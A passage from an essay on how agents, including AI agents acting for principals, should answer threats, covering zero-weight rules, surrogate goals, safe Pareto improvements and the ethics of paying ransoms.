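An obvious fix for the motive rule is to set *w* to 0 only when the agent is choosing whether to concede, and leave it at 1 for rescue and prevention. The agent would then refuse the demand, hire the guards and pay for the vet.

This division has some support in ordinary ethics. In *Moral Coercion*, Bazargan (2014) tries to explain the intuition that people who give in to a certain kind of coercion let evil succeed. On this account, the coercer's malign intentions show in the coerced person's act, and this affects how much weight the resulting harms should get in deliberation. The adjustment applies only to harms that follow from giving in, so it does not weaken the case for a rescue or give a reason to treat the hostage's suffering as nothing.

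The narrower rule needs careful wording. Suppose the threatener demands $1,000 and has a 60% chance of doing $10,000 of harm if refused. Guards would cost $2,000 and cut that chance to 30%.

| Option | Money spent | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $1,000 | $0 |
| Refuse and do nothing | $0 | $6,000 |
| Refuse and hire guards | $2,000 | $3,000 |

When the agent compares the two refusals, it is deciding about prevention, so it counts the harm and prefers the guards, at a total of $5,000 against $6,000. When it compares payment with doing nothing, it is deciding whether to concede, so it ignores the harm and prefers to do nothing. But when it compares payment with the guards, it is also deciding whether to concede, and on money alone it prefers to pay. Its preferences therefore run in a circle, which breaks an axiom of expected utility theory. Someone could exploit the agent by charging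 a small fee for each switch round the circle.

The remedy is for the agent to decide in two steps. It first rules out paying, then gives the harm full weight when choosing among the remaining options, and so hires the guards. An agent with a refusal policy would do the same, so the narrower rule leads to the same behaviour as a refusal policy that allows no exceptions.

Unlike an ordinary refusal policy, the narrower rule doesn't let the agent concede when refusal keeps failing, unless choosing a policy counts as preventing harm. If it does count, the agent gives the harm full weight when choosing how to respond to threats, so it must still weigh all the costs of refusing.

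The agent is also tempted again to look for payments that don't count as concessions, because it wants the hostage safe. Under prevention, giving a go-between $1,000 for "security services" would be worthwhile, since it would remove $6,000 of expected harm. The guards also show any observer that the agent cares about the hostage. The full zero-weight rule avoids both problems only because an agent following it has no interest in the hostage's safety.

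A designer could divide the work between two systems. One, with *w* at 0, would respond to demands and control the money. The other, with *w* at 1, would have a budget that it could spend only on guards, locks and medical care. A threatener would then have to find a way to get money from the second budget, perhaps by selling locks.

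## The view that threats should be redirected at something that does not matter

A surrogate goal gives an agent an additional concern about something that does not matter, while leaving its concern about real harm unchanged. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work at the Center in 2016, and Baumann coined the term in a blog post the next year.

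### The platinum sphere

Baumann imagines Alice, who wants money but cares even more about staying alive, and Bob, who might threaten to kill her unless she pays. Alice finds a way to change her utility function. She now also cares strongly about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. If *U* is her old utility function and *V* measures how much she minds the sphere, her new one is

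*U*′ = *U* + *V*

If Alice dreads the sphere at least as much as death, and making it costs Bob no more than killing her, he can extract as much money by threatening to make it. If she refuses and he goes ahead, the world contains an odd lump of metal and Alice is alive. (The lump would weigh almost 900 kg, so for small threats she would need to dread something cheaper.)

The new goal should hardly ever matter when nobody is making threats, or Alice will waste effort on it. Platinum spheres of that exact size don't occur in nature, so she can normally ignore them. Baumann also suggests a dormant version, in which she minds only spheres that someone makes to carry out a threat. That would prevent the waste, but she would then have to distinguish threats from ordinary trade.

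The new goal should also be separate from the old ones. If Alice chose "prevent murder", Bob could target both goals with a single death threat. Even if she chose the sphere, he might threaten both it and her life to put as much pressure on her as possible. Baumann proposes that Alice regard larger spheres as worse, without limit, so that a threatener who wants to raise the stakes can threaten a bigger sphere.

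### What the principal still loses

Suppose the owner of the $10,000 in the button case, the principal, has an AI agent deal with threats for him. The agent cares about his money as much as he does, but it would also mind a certain brass sphere existing slightly more than him losing the $10,000. Having the sphere made costs the threatener $499, a dollar less than pressing the button.

| What happens | Threatener has | Principal has |
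|---|---|---|
| The agent pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| The agent refuses and the threatener presses the button | $9,500 | $0 |
| The agent refuses and the threatener makes the sphere | $9,501 | $10,000 |

The surrogate goal does not change the first row. Suppose the agent faces 100 threats, pays 50 times and refuses 50 times, and threateners carry out 4 of the refused threats. If they use the button, the principal loses $50,000 in payments and $40,000 in executed threats. If they use the sphere, he loses only the $50,000 in payments.

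A surrogate goal gives the agent one more thing to care about and leaves it paying threateners as often as before, whereas the zero-weight rule makes it care about less and pay none of them. The agent still has *w* at 1 for real harm, so it would still pay for a rescue. Threateners might punish a firm policy of refusal, but they have no reason to punish a surrogate goal, because they collect the same money and save a dollar whenever they carry out a threat.

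Hostages could benefit even more than the principal, since they suffer only when someone carries out a threat. But threats against hostages are also harder to redirect, because several parties may care about the same hostage. Baumann's example is Alice's family, who also want her to live. Suppose ten charities would each pay $1,000 to prevent an act of cruelty to animals that costs the threatener $500. One threat against the animals can then bring in $10,000. If each charity redirects threats to a different $499 sphere, the threatener needs ten spheres, at a cost of $4,990, to put the same pressure on all of them, so it will probably go back to threatening the animals.

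If the charities shared a sphere, a charity for horses would have to worry about threats meant for a charity for hens, even though their concerns may overlap only in part. Baumann suggests choosing surrogate goals so that any two overlap exactly as much as the real goals they stand for. He sees no obvious way for many agents to agree on such a scheme. Some might also do better by breaking it, for instance by choosing a rarer surrogate that fewer threats would affect.

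### How attractive the surrogate should be

Baumann calls a change threatener-neutral if it makes threatening the agent neither more nor less attractive. If the sphere is too cheap to make, threateners will make more threats and larger demands, and if it is too expensive, they will keep using the button as their threat.

*Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) states this requirement in terms of how the target responds to threats. A surrogate threat is a threat to do something that would cost the threatener something but would not affect the target's original goals. The target's policy is α-concession-equivalent if, for any demand, the target is as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible threat against its original goals that would cost the threatener α times as much to carry out. At α = 1.25, the target responds to a sphere threat that would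 cost $400 to carry out as it would to a button threat that would cost $500.

At α = 1, the threatener has no reason to prefer either threat. If α is slightly above 1, it prefers the surrogate threat and has almost no reason to change its demand. A higher α compensates the threatener for the risk that the agent won't take the surrogate threat seriously. An agent can follow such a policy without disliking spheres, so a surrogate goal is only one way to achieve concession equivalence.

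A one-dollar difference is enough only if both sides know what each threat would cost. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, considers a threatener that knows more about its costs than the target does. Carrying out a threat might damage its reputation, for example, or provoke a third party. Let θ_O be the threatener's payoff from harming the original goal and θ_S its payoff from harming the surrogate. It threatens the surrogate only if θ_S is greater than θ_O. If *T* is the harm to the original goal and *p* is the chance that the threatener carries out the threat, the surrogate goal saves the target on average

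*p* × *T* × P(θ_S > θ_O)

But a threatener that has less to lose from a breakdown can bargain for more. Baumann calculates the payment with the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. With *b* for the threat's credibility, on a scale from 0 to 1, the target can expect to pay an extra

*b* × E[max(θ_S − θ_O, 0)] / 2

where E stands for the average. To put this in dollars, suppose the cost of pressing the button averages $500 and varies independently of the cost of the sphere, each with a standard deviation of $100. Let *p* be 4%, as in the hundred threats above, and *b* be 0.2, at which the model predicts a payment of $950.

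| How much cheaper the sphere is on average | Chance that the threatener chooses it | Harm avoided per threat | Extra payment per threat | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | $200 | $6 | $194 |
| $100 | 76% | $304 | $12 | $292 |
| $200 | 92% | $369 | $21 | $348 |
| $300 | 98% | $393 | $30 | $363 |
| $400 | 99.8% | $399 | $40 | $359 |

A discount of $300 is the best of those listed. Larger discounts attract few additional threateners to the sphere, while the payments keep rising. If threateners carried out only one threat in 2,500, the harm avoided would be at most $4 per threat, and the surrogate would lose money at every discount in the table. Baumann concludes that some targets might do better without a surrogate, though a large *T* could still make one worthwhile. His model also omits any new threats that a cheap surrogate would attract, so it probably favours large discounts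 too much.

### Convincing the threatener

If Bob doesn't believe that Alice dreads the sphere, he will threaten her life instead. She still cares about her life and will respond as she would have before, so the surrogate goal protects her only if Bob believes she has it. She could also pretend to have the goal, but Bob might realize she is pretending.

Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, points out that people learn about an agent's values largely by watching what it does. Someone who looks both ways before crossing the road probably wants to live. But a well-chosen surrogate goal almost never affects what the agent does, so others can't learn about it this way. The agent could spend some money on preventing spheres to show that it cares, but surrogate goals are meant partly to avoid that waste.

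Once Alice has the goal, she also has a reason to keep it secret, because anyone who learns of it can threaten her with a sphere. Baumann therefore thinks it is easier to announce the change before making it. He hopes that advanced AI systems will be able to show others their goals directly, or to run accurate simulations of each other. Either ability would remove the need to prove the change by wasting money, though nobody can yet read a trained system's goals.

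### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and at least one party better off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study people who send representatives to bargain for them and who, by default, would tell each representative to do the best it can. They ask whether different instructions could leave everyone at least as well off as the default ones, however the representatives would have bargained under the default.

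DiGiovanni defines a safe Pareto improvement in general terms. Let **p** be the list of strategies that the parties would have used, and let **f** be a rule that changes them. Then **f** is a safe Pareto improvement if, for every **p** in some specified set, each party does at least as well under **f**(**p**) as under **p**. It is "safe" because this holds for every **p** in the set, so nobody has to predict how the bargaining will go or agree on what would be fair.

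The surrogate goal in the button case is roughly of this kind. Neither party is worse off with the sphere than with the button, whether or not the agent would have paid and whether or not the threatener would have acted. DiGiovanni calls it approximate because the threatener's small saving might lead it to demand slightly more. Simulated conflict is another example. Two parties bargain exactly as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. DiGiovanni mentions single combat as a possible historical precedent.

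The approach is useful when people can't agree on what would happen without it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight*, introducing a talk by Nathaniel Sauerberg, explains that players may not know how a game would go by default, and that posturing may stop them from revealing what they expect. Sauerberg looks for commitments that improve a game's payoffs while keeping it strategically the same. These exist only for some games, and part of his work is to describe when.

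### When each side would choose the change

A change that would benefit everyone if they all adopted it can still fail because one party expects to do better by staying out. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) proves results about when each party would choose to join. In a program game, each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then picks a move.

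In one example, two AI assistants try to arrange a meeting for their principals. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second is worth 1 and 3, and a third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants name different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. Each assistant expects the other to give way to a stubborn program, so each submits a program that always names its own principal's favourite slot, and no meeting takes place.

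A renegotiation program keeps the stubborn program as its default but first checks what the two defaults would do against each other. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same better outcome, they carry it out. Otherwise they follow their defaults. If both propose the third slot, each principal gets 1 instead of 0.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that a player never expects to lose by adding this step, provided it is certain that nobody will punish a program for being willing to renegotiate. If the other program won't renegotiate, or proposes something else, the outcome is the same as without the step. If the proposals match, the player does at least as well. Because this proof establishes only that a player does no worse, DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that players renegotiate when they expect the same payoff either way.

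The players still have to propose the same improvement, and they may disagree about which one, just as they disagreed about the slot. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. To get around it, the 2025 paper has each program list a set of outcomes it would accept, which can depend on the other program. A shared rule then picks an outcome from the overlap.

An outcome is efficient if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse, and a player's floor is its lowest payoff in any efficient outcome. A player can add outcomes to its list that bring both sides up to at least their floors, as long as they don't give the opponent more than its floor or what it was already getting, whichever is higher. The opponent then has no incentive to reject the outcomes the player likes best. If both players add such outcomes, neither ends up below its floor. In the scheduling game,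 each player's floor is 1. The paper also shows that renegotiation can't guarantee players more than their floors.

How much this helps against a threat depends on how much the threatener could demand. If the threatener could never get more than $1,000 in the button case, the target is guaranteed at least $9,000 and the threatener at least $10,000. A breakdown would then destroy at most $1,000 instead of $10,500. But if the threatener could demand everything the target owns, the target is guaranteed nothing more than the $0 the button would leave it with, and the guarantee only saves the threatener its $500. In the animal version, where $30,000 of cruelty is at stake and the target has $10,000 to hand over, the guarantee limits the target's loss to $10,000. So the guarantee is most useful when the threatened harm is much worse than losing everything the target could pay.

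The results assume that players know one another's payoffs, can read one another's code and submit their programs at the same time. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument doesn't need simultaneous commitments, though this still needs checking.

The assumption about punishment looks less secure. An opponent might check only whether a program renegotiates at all, then bargain harder against any program that does. Lukas Finnveden also found that the program in the 2025 paper offers its fallback without conditions, so an opponent risks little by bargaining more aggressively. DiGiovanni agrees that the program needs reworking and expects that making the offer conditional will fix it, but has not yet confirmed this formally. The proof still holds under its assumptions, but real players now seem less likely to satisfy them.

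A player must also be able to check how the other program would have behaved in different circumstances. Otherwise it can't tell whether the other side has raised its demands because it expects to renegotiate. DiGiovanni suggests that surrogate goals may avoid this requirement. If a principal hands all the bargaining to an agent with a surrogate goal, others might only need to verify that the agent has that goal.

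### Higher demands once conflict is cheap

People may take more risks when they have insurance, and they could likewise take more risks in bargaining when conflict is less harmful. In the hundred threats above, the principal lost $50,000 in payments even when every threat was aimed at the sphere. If he is sure that threateners will always choose the sphere, he would be better off with an agent that never pays. He is therefore tempted to make the agent more stubborn before putting it in charge.

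A threatener that suspects this has no reason to accept the sphere as a substitute. It may go back to the button, hoping that a threat to real money will get a better response. If the agent now refuses every threat and threateners still carry out 8% of refused threats, they will press the button 8 times instead of 4. The principal saves the money he would have paid, but twice as many real threats are carried out, and if those threats were against hostages, twice as many hostages would suffer.

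This is one way to understand Kovarik's objection that the framing of these proposals is unrealistic. The proposals start from how the parties would have bargained without the improvement, but parties who know it is coming may bargain differently. DiGiovanni also cites a related remark by Oesterheld, who said that if he were going to have an AI manage his resources in 20 years, it would be a problem if he made many decisions differently in the meantime because he knew the AI would use surrogate goals.

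DiGiovanni considers two conditions that might prevent this. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demands it would have made if the other side had not joined the safe Pareto improvement, so a party that joins faces no harder bargaining than if it had stayed out. Under foreknowledge independence, the agent makes the same demands it would have made if it had known beforehand that the other side would not join.

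An agent can meet the first condition and fail the second. Suppose it demands 60% of some resource whether or not the other side joins, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known the other side would stay out. If the other side stays out and demands 50%, the two demands are incompatible and can lead to a real conflict that a 50% demand would have avoided. Foreknowledge independence would prevent this. DiGiovanni says the exact argument for requiring it is still unclear, although some researchers consider it important.

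A principal could come closer to meeting it by giving the agent the surrogate goal first and then letting the agent decide how to bargain. The agent would strongly want to avoid the sphere, so it would have no reason to be reckless about threats to create one. A principal who sets the bargaining policy himself knows that the sphere would do him no harm. This seems a good reply for a single agent that takes over at once, but a weaker one for a principal who spends years choosing and training the agent with the sphere in mind.

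A threatener might also refuse a harmless substitute to avoid looking soft. A 2026 post listed in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* names signalling aggressiveness as an obstacle, alongside higher demands and the selection problem.

### Oesterheld's gap in the justification

Even if everyone prefers the sphere to the button, they may have other options they like better. Oesterheld calls this a gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements. DiGiovanni restates it in terms of the delegated games. The original proof compares the new instructions with only one default, in which the representatives play the real game, and not with every other set of instructions the principals could have given.

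In the button case, the principal could leave the agent as it is, give it the surrogate goal or tell it never to pay. The surrogate goal is better than the first option, but once he is willing to depart from that default, this comparison gives him no reason to choose the surrogate goal over never paying. The threatener also has other options, such as committing to ignore spheres.

One reply is to find a change that improves on any strategy the parties might have chosen, so that the argument no longer depends on a particular default. The 2025 paper tries to do this by adding renegotiation to whatever program a player was going to use. Even a player that intended never to give in to threats can add it, because it would still refuse but would also offer a less destructive outcome if the refusal leads to conflict.

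Oesterheld has also discussed splitting the decision into stages, with the surrogate goal adopted before any other bargaining commitment. The order matters in the button case because, if the principal first commits the agent never to pay and only later gives it a dread of brass spheres, a threatener knows that threatening to have a sphere made will get it no money, and so has no reason to have one made.

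## The view that every harm counts in full, whoever caused it and why

A refusal policy protects hostages only if it deters threats, and a surrogate goal protects them only if threateners accept the substitute. When either fails, somebody suffers. On the full-weight view, a captor's motive may help predict what the captor will do next, but it doesn't make the hostage's pain count for less.

Someone who holds the full-weight view responds to a threat by asking whether the harm to the hostage would be worse than the concession. Supporters of a refusal policy agree about how much the hostage's pain matters, but they stick to their earlier decision to refuse.

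### What the hostage can complain of

A robber in a California restaurant held a gun to the back of a customer, Kathy Brown, and told a clerk to open the till. The clerk said she would have to fetch a key. The robber pushed the gun harder and threatened to shoot, Brown screamed at the clerk to open the drawer, and the clerk did. Brown's life had been at risk over the restaurant's money, and she later sued the restaurant for the harm its delay had caused her.

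In *Kentucky Fried Chicken of Cal., Inc. v. Superior Court* (1997), the Supreme Court of California held by four votes to three that a shop has no duty to give in to a robber to protect a customer, because such a duty would encourage more crimes of this kind. The lower court had ruled for Brown, the customer. It thought opening a till was a slight burden and doubted that street robbers know negligence law. It also noted that local police pamphlets advised people never to refuse an armed robber.

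The majority relied partly on an Illinois case from 1973, in which a teller refused a robber's demand and the robber shot his hostage. The Illinois court conceded that its ruling for the teller's employer might seem "harsh and unjust", but said it had to protect future customers, whom the hostage had never agreed to protect.

The better charge against the teller is abandoning the hostage. The teller could have tried to save the hostage with somebody else's money, and refused for the sake of people whom nobody had yet threatened. It seems too strong to say that the refusal used the hostage as a means of deterring other robbers. Someone who experiments on unwilling people needs them to get results, but the employer's policy would have worked just as well if the robber had lost his nerve and gone home.

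The Conversation's *Paying ransom for hostages is sometimes the right thing to do*, written after the Islamic State killed a British aid worker in 2014, bases a similar complaint on the duty of care. It argues that a parent must pay a modest ransom if a kidnapper will otherwise kill their child and there is no other safe way out. Letting the child die to discourage other kidnappers would breach the parent's duty. The article argues that a state has a comparable duty to its citizens, which creates a presumption in favour of paying. *Kidnapped*, a 2017 article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, likewise derives an obligation to pay from the state's duty to protect its citizens from murder, although stronger reasons can override it. It concludes that the risk of encouraging more kidnappings is not a strong enough reason to do so.

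Duties of this kind cover only some hostages, since a parent's duty is to their own child. The full-weight view covers the others too. The migrants Belarus sent to the Polish border to put pressure on Poland were not Polish citizens, but their suffering was no less bad for that. The philosopher Giles Howdle calls this tactic moral blackmail. He thinks Poland could be justified in refusing to give in if giving in would lead to more such crises and more suffering in total, but that it is far from obvious whether it would.

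### Counting every life and still refusing

Howdle's test is impartial and consequentialist. Consequentialists judge an act by its results, and impartial ones count everyone's welfare equally, so they have no reason to discount a hostage's pain. But they need not favour paying a ransom. In the World Economic Forum's *Should governments ever pay ransoms?* (2014), the philosopher Peter Singer counts every life and concludes that no government should ever pay terrorists.

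Singer's argument rests on the later victims of ransom payments as well as on deterrence. He cites an estimate that terrorist groups received $125 million in ransoms over six years, and says the money armed militants who went on to kill a larger number of people. Nobody could picture those victims in advance. Singer regards the Rule of Rescue, the urge to spend almost anything on a victim we can identify, as a fact about human psychology and not a moral principle. *Terror and Morality* reaches the same conclusion from Kant, arguing that if every life has equal and infinite worth, all we can do is count lives and save as many as possible.

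France reportedly paid $40 million in 2013 for four hostages. If that sum enabled militants to kill five other people, the payment was a mistake on a simple count of lives, even if it encouraged no further kidnappings. *Kidnapped* makes a related objection, which it presents as stronger than the one about future kidnappings. A state that pays becomes complicit in the injustices its money funds, so paying is wrong unless the state can offset them.

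Both objections depend on what the threatener does with the concession. In the animal version of the button case, the threatener may spend the $1,000 on something the target thinks is worthless but harmless. Paying would then fund no further harm, and a consequentialist who wanted to refuse would have to argue that refusing deters future threats.

### What potential hostages would choose

The best reply to the hostage's complaint is that hostages might have wanted the rule before they were seized. Suppose 1,000 people run the same risk of being kidnapped. If targets pay, kidnappers seize 100 of them and release them all. If targets refuse, kidnappers seize only 5, and kill them. Refusal therefore replaces each person's 10% chance of captivity with a 0.5% chance of death.

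Let *c* be how bad captivity is as a fraction of how bad death is. The harm to each person is 0.1 × *c* on average under paying and 0.005 under refusing, so refusing is better only if *c* is above 5%. For someone who would otherwise have 40 good years left, a harm 5% as bad as death is roughly as bad as losing two years. Months in a cell with armed guards, and the nightmares afterwards, might well be that bad, but a weekend in a locked hotel room would not be.

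The answer changes quickly with the numbers:

| If targets pay | If targets refuse | Refusal is a gain if captivity is worse than |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seized, all released | 5 seized and killed | 5% of death |
| 100 seized, all released | 20 seized and killed | 20% of death |
| 100 seized, all released | 50 seized and killed | 50% of death |
| 100 seized, 97 released and 3 killed | 5 seized and killed | 2.1% of death |
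| 100 seized, 95 released and 5 killed | 5 seized and killed | nothing: any captivity is enough |

The calculation also assumes that the people who benefit from refusal are the same people who may die because of it. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 work in guarded offices and 100 are aid workers. If targets pay, kidnappers seize a tenth of each group. If targets refuse, kidnappers who want money leave the offices alone, but a few who also have political motives still seize and kill 5 aid workers. The office staff benefit from refusal whatever the value of *c*. The aid workers trade a 10% chance of captivity for a 5% chance of death, so they benefit only if captivity is more than half as bad as dying. The total is the same as before, but the aid workers have good reason to object.

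Finkelstein's *Reason and Morals in Hostage Negotiations* (2016) asks whether people designing a new society would want to ban deals with kidnappers if they did not know who would be kidnapped. She suspects they might not. They would consider how terrible it would be to die when somebody could have bought their freedom, and might want to keep that option even if it led to more kidnappings. On the figures above, they would have to dread a 0.5% chance of death more than a 10% chance of captivity. Many people would, and it is hard to call that a mistake.

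Finkelstein adds that a state could deter kidnappers with harsher punishments and leave families free to negotiate. But her example assumes weak law enforcement, and a heavier sentence does little to deter someone who doesn't expect to serve it. At the French price of $10 million a hostage, if the police catch one kidnapper in a hundred, the punishment would have to be as bad for him as losing $1 billion to deter him.

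There is a little evidence about what people prefer. In *Popular Support for the No-Concessions Policy in Terrorist Hostage Takings*, Mertes, Böhm and Hüffmeier (2024) asked 301 Americans whether the government should never concede to terrorist demands. The average answer was 4.96 on a scale from 1 to 7, a lean towards refusal. But across the paper's three studies, most people considered only one side of the dilemma or had an incomplete picture of it, and support for concessions rose when the researchers explained the benefits. Few respondents can have expected to become hostages, so the results are better evidence of what voters prefer than of what aid workers prefer.

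### Judging complaints before or after the event

Even if every potential hostage would choose refusal, the ones who die may still have a complaint. Contractualists, who have debated cases like this for years, follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in holding that an act is right if it follows a principle nobody could reasonably reject. Each person may object only on their own behalf, so a million mild headaches never add up to a reason to let one person die.

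Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, describes two views of how people can object to a principle. On the ex ante view, they object based on the prospects it gives them beforehand, discounting each possible harm by how unlikely it is. On the ex post view, they object based on what actually happens to them.

In this example, death has a score of 100 and captivity a score of 20. Before the event, each of the 1,000 people has a complaint of 2 points if targets pay (10% of 20) and 0.5 if they refuse (0.5% of 100), so the ex ante view favours refusal. After the event, the strongest complaint against paying is a former captive's 20, and the strongest against refusal is a dead hostage's 100, so the ex post view favours paying. We can apply the ex post view without knowing who will die, because if the risks are independent, there is a 99.3% chance that refusal will kill at least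 one of the 1,000.

Suikkanen describes a rule that makes the ex ante view look bad. The rule subjects a few randomly chosen people to painful and dangerous medical experiments, whether they agree or not. It may improve everyone's prospects, because everyone benefits from the research and hardly anyone is chosen, but few people would accept it.

Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, raises the same problem with a hostage case. A villain has put 26 people in glass boxes. He will either shoot at one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose heavy glass will deflect the bullets but leave the occupants disfigured. On a scale from 0 for death to 10 for full health, disfigurement leaves a person at 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists agree that you should save her. Now suppose the boxes are opaque. Each hostage can expect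 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so on the ex ante view you should let him kill whoever is in the weak box. Rüger sees no reason why it should matter that you no longer know who that is.

The ex post view has equally strange results. The philosopher Johann Frick imagines a million children with a fatal virus. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with one paralysed leg. The other gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 will die. On the ex post view, we should choose the first, because a child who dies has a stronger complaint than one with a paralysed leg. Critics add that the view would rule out aviation. It would also favour paying hostage-takers even if refusing led to one death and spared the other 999 people captivity. Most of us find that too strict, and I doubt anyone would run a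 society on it.

The vaccine is a poor model for a ransom demand, though, because by the time the demand arrives everyone knows who will die. In another of Frick's cases, which is closer, a miner named Jones is trapped and will die without a costly rescue. The same money could cut the risk of a fatal accident for 100 other miners from 3% to 1%, which would save two lives on average. Frick holds the ex ante view and still says we should rescue Jones, who faces certain death, while the money would lower each of the other miners' risk by only 2 percentage points.

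A hostage is in much the same position as Jones. Suppose the hostage will die unless the ransom is paid, but paying it will lead to one more kidnapping, and later release, among the other 999 people. Each of them then bears an extra 0.1% chance of captivity. So the ex ante view supports a refusal policy when people choose it in advance, but supports paying when they decide about a particular hostage. Frick responds to rules like the one about medical experiments by requiring that each step of a procedure be justifiable to everyone when someone takes it. A refusal policy seems to fail that test once someone has been taken hostage.

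Frick does not think Jones should be saved however many others would die. If there were 1,000 other miners and 20 expected deaths among them, he would let Jones die, but he admits that this relies on considerations from outside contractualism. Rüger objects that if contractualists appeal to the total number of lives whenever their theory gives an unwelcome answer, it is unclear what the theory contributes.

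Others have looked for a middle position. Suikkanen would let people object both to the harm they suffer and to the risks they face. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* would discount a complaint when the harm depends on real chance, but not when people simply don't know who will suffer it. If a kidnapper had already chosen his next victim, that person's complaint would then count almost in full, even if nobody else knew who it was. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the ex ante view can't explain why the victims of useful but risky practices should receive compensation. People who are safer because of a refusal policy seem to owe something to the families of those who die under it, although compensating the families doesn't help those who died.

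The reply from potential hostages is therefore strongest for a group whose members run similar risks and have accepted the policy beforehand. That might describe a union of war reporters, but it does not describe a customer in a restaurant.

### Hostages created to be threatened

Some hostages could never have accepted the policy, because without the threat they would not exist. For example, a threatener might breed animals in order to threaten to mistreat them. *Convergence and Compromise* predicts that people will be able to design digital minds, and describes a minority who care about such minds paying everyone else to treat them well. That is a trade, but someone indifferent to digital minds could also exploit the minority's concern by creating minds and threatening to torment them.

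Suppose the threatener will create the victims only if the target refuses, and that they will exist in torment. A policy of refusal may reduce the number of such beings, which is a strong reason to adopt it, but it can't be justified to any of them as having lowered their own risk. Unlike the 1,000 people, they were never alive with a good chance of escaping. The case for refusal then has to rest on adding up suffering across different beings, which a consequentialist can do but a contractualist has ruled out.

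On the full-weight view, the suffering of beings created only as leverage counts even if they can't complain of the act that created them. One might argue that they can't, because they would never have lived without it, but that is little comfort to them if their lives contain nothing but suffering.

These threats can also involve far more victims than kidnapping, since kidnappers can seize only people who already exist. Suppose someone known to pay faces 100 threats, each to create and torment 1,000 minds, and pays every time, so no minds suffer. Someone known to refuse faces only one such threat, but the threatener carries it out. In that case 1,000 minds suffer, even though a reputation for refusing prevented the other 99 threats.

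If the threatener creates the minds before making its demand, the comparison looks more like the earlier one. An agent that gives in faces 100 threateners, who create 100,000 minds and release them, while an agent that refuses faces one threatener, who torments 1,000. Refusal then causes less suffering if being held hostage is more than 1% as bad as being tormented. This assumes that the threateners release the minds instead of keeping them for later threats.

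### What the view recommends and what it costs

Someone who holds the full-weight view will usually recommend deciding case by case. The Conversation suggests that the presumption in favour of paying weakens if there is little hope that the captors will release the hostage, if the price runs to tens of millions of pounds, or if the hostage ignored official warnings not to travel. The presumption strengthens if there are many hostages, or if the state sent them into danger. The Mishnah, the early collection of Jewish law, limits the price. Israel National News quotes it as saying that one does not ransom captives "for more than their value", for the sake of the good order of the world. Such a limit amounts to a policy of refusing every demand above it, and a hostage whose captors ask for more can make the same complaint as Brown.

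The legal counterpart of deciding case by case is the ordinary standard of reasonable care. A dissent in *Kentucky Fried Chicken of California, Inc. v. Superior Court* argued that a jury should have decided whether the clerk acted reasonably in the circumstances. The jury could then have treated a clerk who refused to give up a day's takings differently from one who refused to hand over a gun.

Volokh (2022) defends the opposite approach in *The Right to Defy Criminal Demands*. He recognises that bystanders have a right not to be unreasonably endangered, but thinks the law should not add its own penalties to a criminal's threats. If neighbours could close an abortion clinic because arsonists might attack it, the courts would be helping the arsonists. Volokh is more willing to let the law require guards, barriers or warnings, though he worries about the expense and about the privacy of people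 who would have to warn others.

Guards and barriers suit this view well because they protect hostages without rewarding anyone. *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that trying hard to prevent value-destroying threats would be worthwhile, even if it meant giving up a lot. It also notes that existing laws against extortion do not rule out such threats, and expresses doubt that parties with different values would all accept a legal system that reliably stopped them.

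Rescue is more dangerous. Luke Somers, an American held in Yemen, and a South African hostage died during a rescue attempt in December 2014. According to Finkelstein, they were hours from release under a deal their families had negotiated. The families had kept the deal from the American government because it violated official policy.

The main problem with the view is that the agent becomes known for giving in to threats. According to the World Economic Forum article, France paid $58 million in ransoms between 2008 and 2014, more than any other country. The article quotes a journalist who calls the prospect of millions of dollars for a Western reporter "universally motivating". Kidnappers can also demand things other than money. In 2014 an Algerian group threatened to kill a French tourist unless France withdrew from military operations against the Islamic State. France refused, and the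 group beheaded him.

An impartial agent is especially vulnerable to threats because a threatener can use any being that can suffer as a hostage. In the animal version of the button case, if the target believes the threat, the threatener could raise its demand from $1,000 to almost $10,000, and come back as soon as the target had more money.

A government might try to avoid this by refusing in public and paying in secret. The Conversation reports that Britain always said it would not negotiate with terrorists in Northern Ireland, but secretly did so in the years before the 1998 peace agreement. Several European governments signed a declaration against ransoms in 2013 and kept paying them. The kidnappers knew this all along, though the public didn't until a newspaper reported it.

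## Can harm created as leverage be defined?

Someone who holds the full-weight view can treat a kidnapping and a flood alike. An agent that refuses threats or gives them no weight has to tell them apart from other dangers and from ordinary business. If its test is too narrow, it will go on paying kidnappers, and if the test is too wide, it will refuse to deal with shopkeepers. Four cases are useful for trying out a test:

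- A kidnapper seizes a child and will kill her unless her parents pay $50,000.
- A seller owns a piano that is worth $4,000 to her and $10,000 to a buyer. She says she will take $9,500 or keep it.
- A union says its members will stop work until their employer raises their pay.
- A builder is putting a road past a neighbour's house because that is the cheapest route. The noise will do $10,000 of harm, and he will move the road if the neighbour pays him.

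Most people would want the test to catch the kidnapper and let the seller and the builder through. They would disagree about the union.

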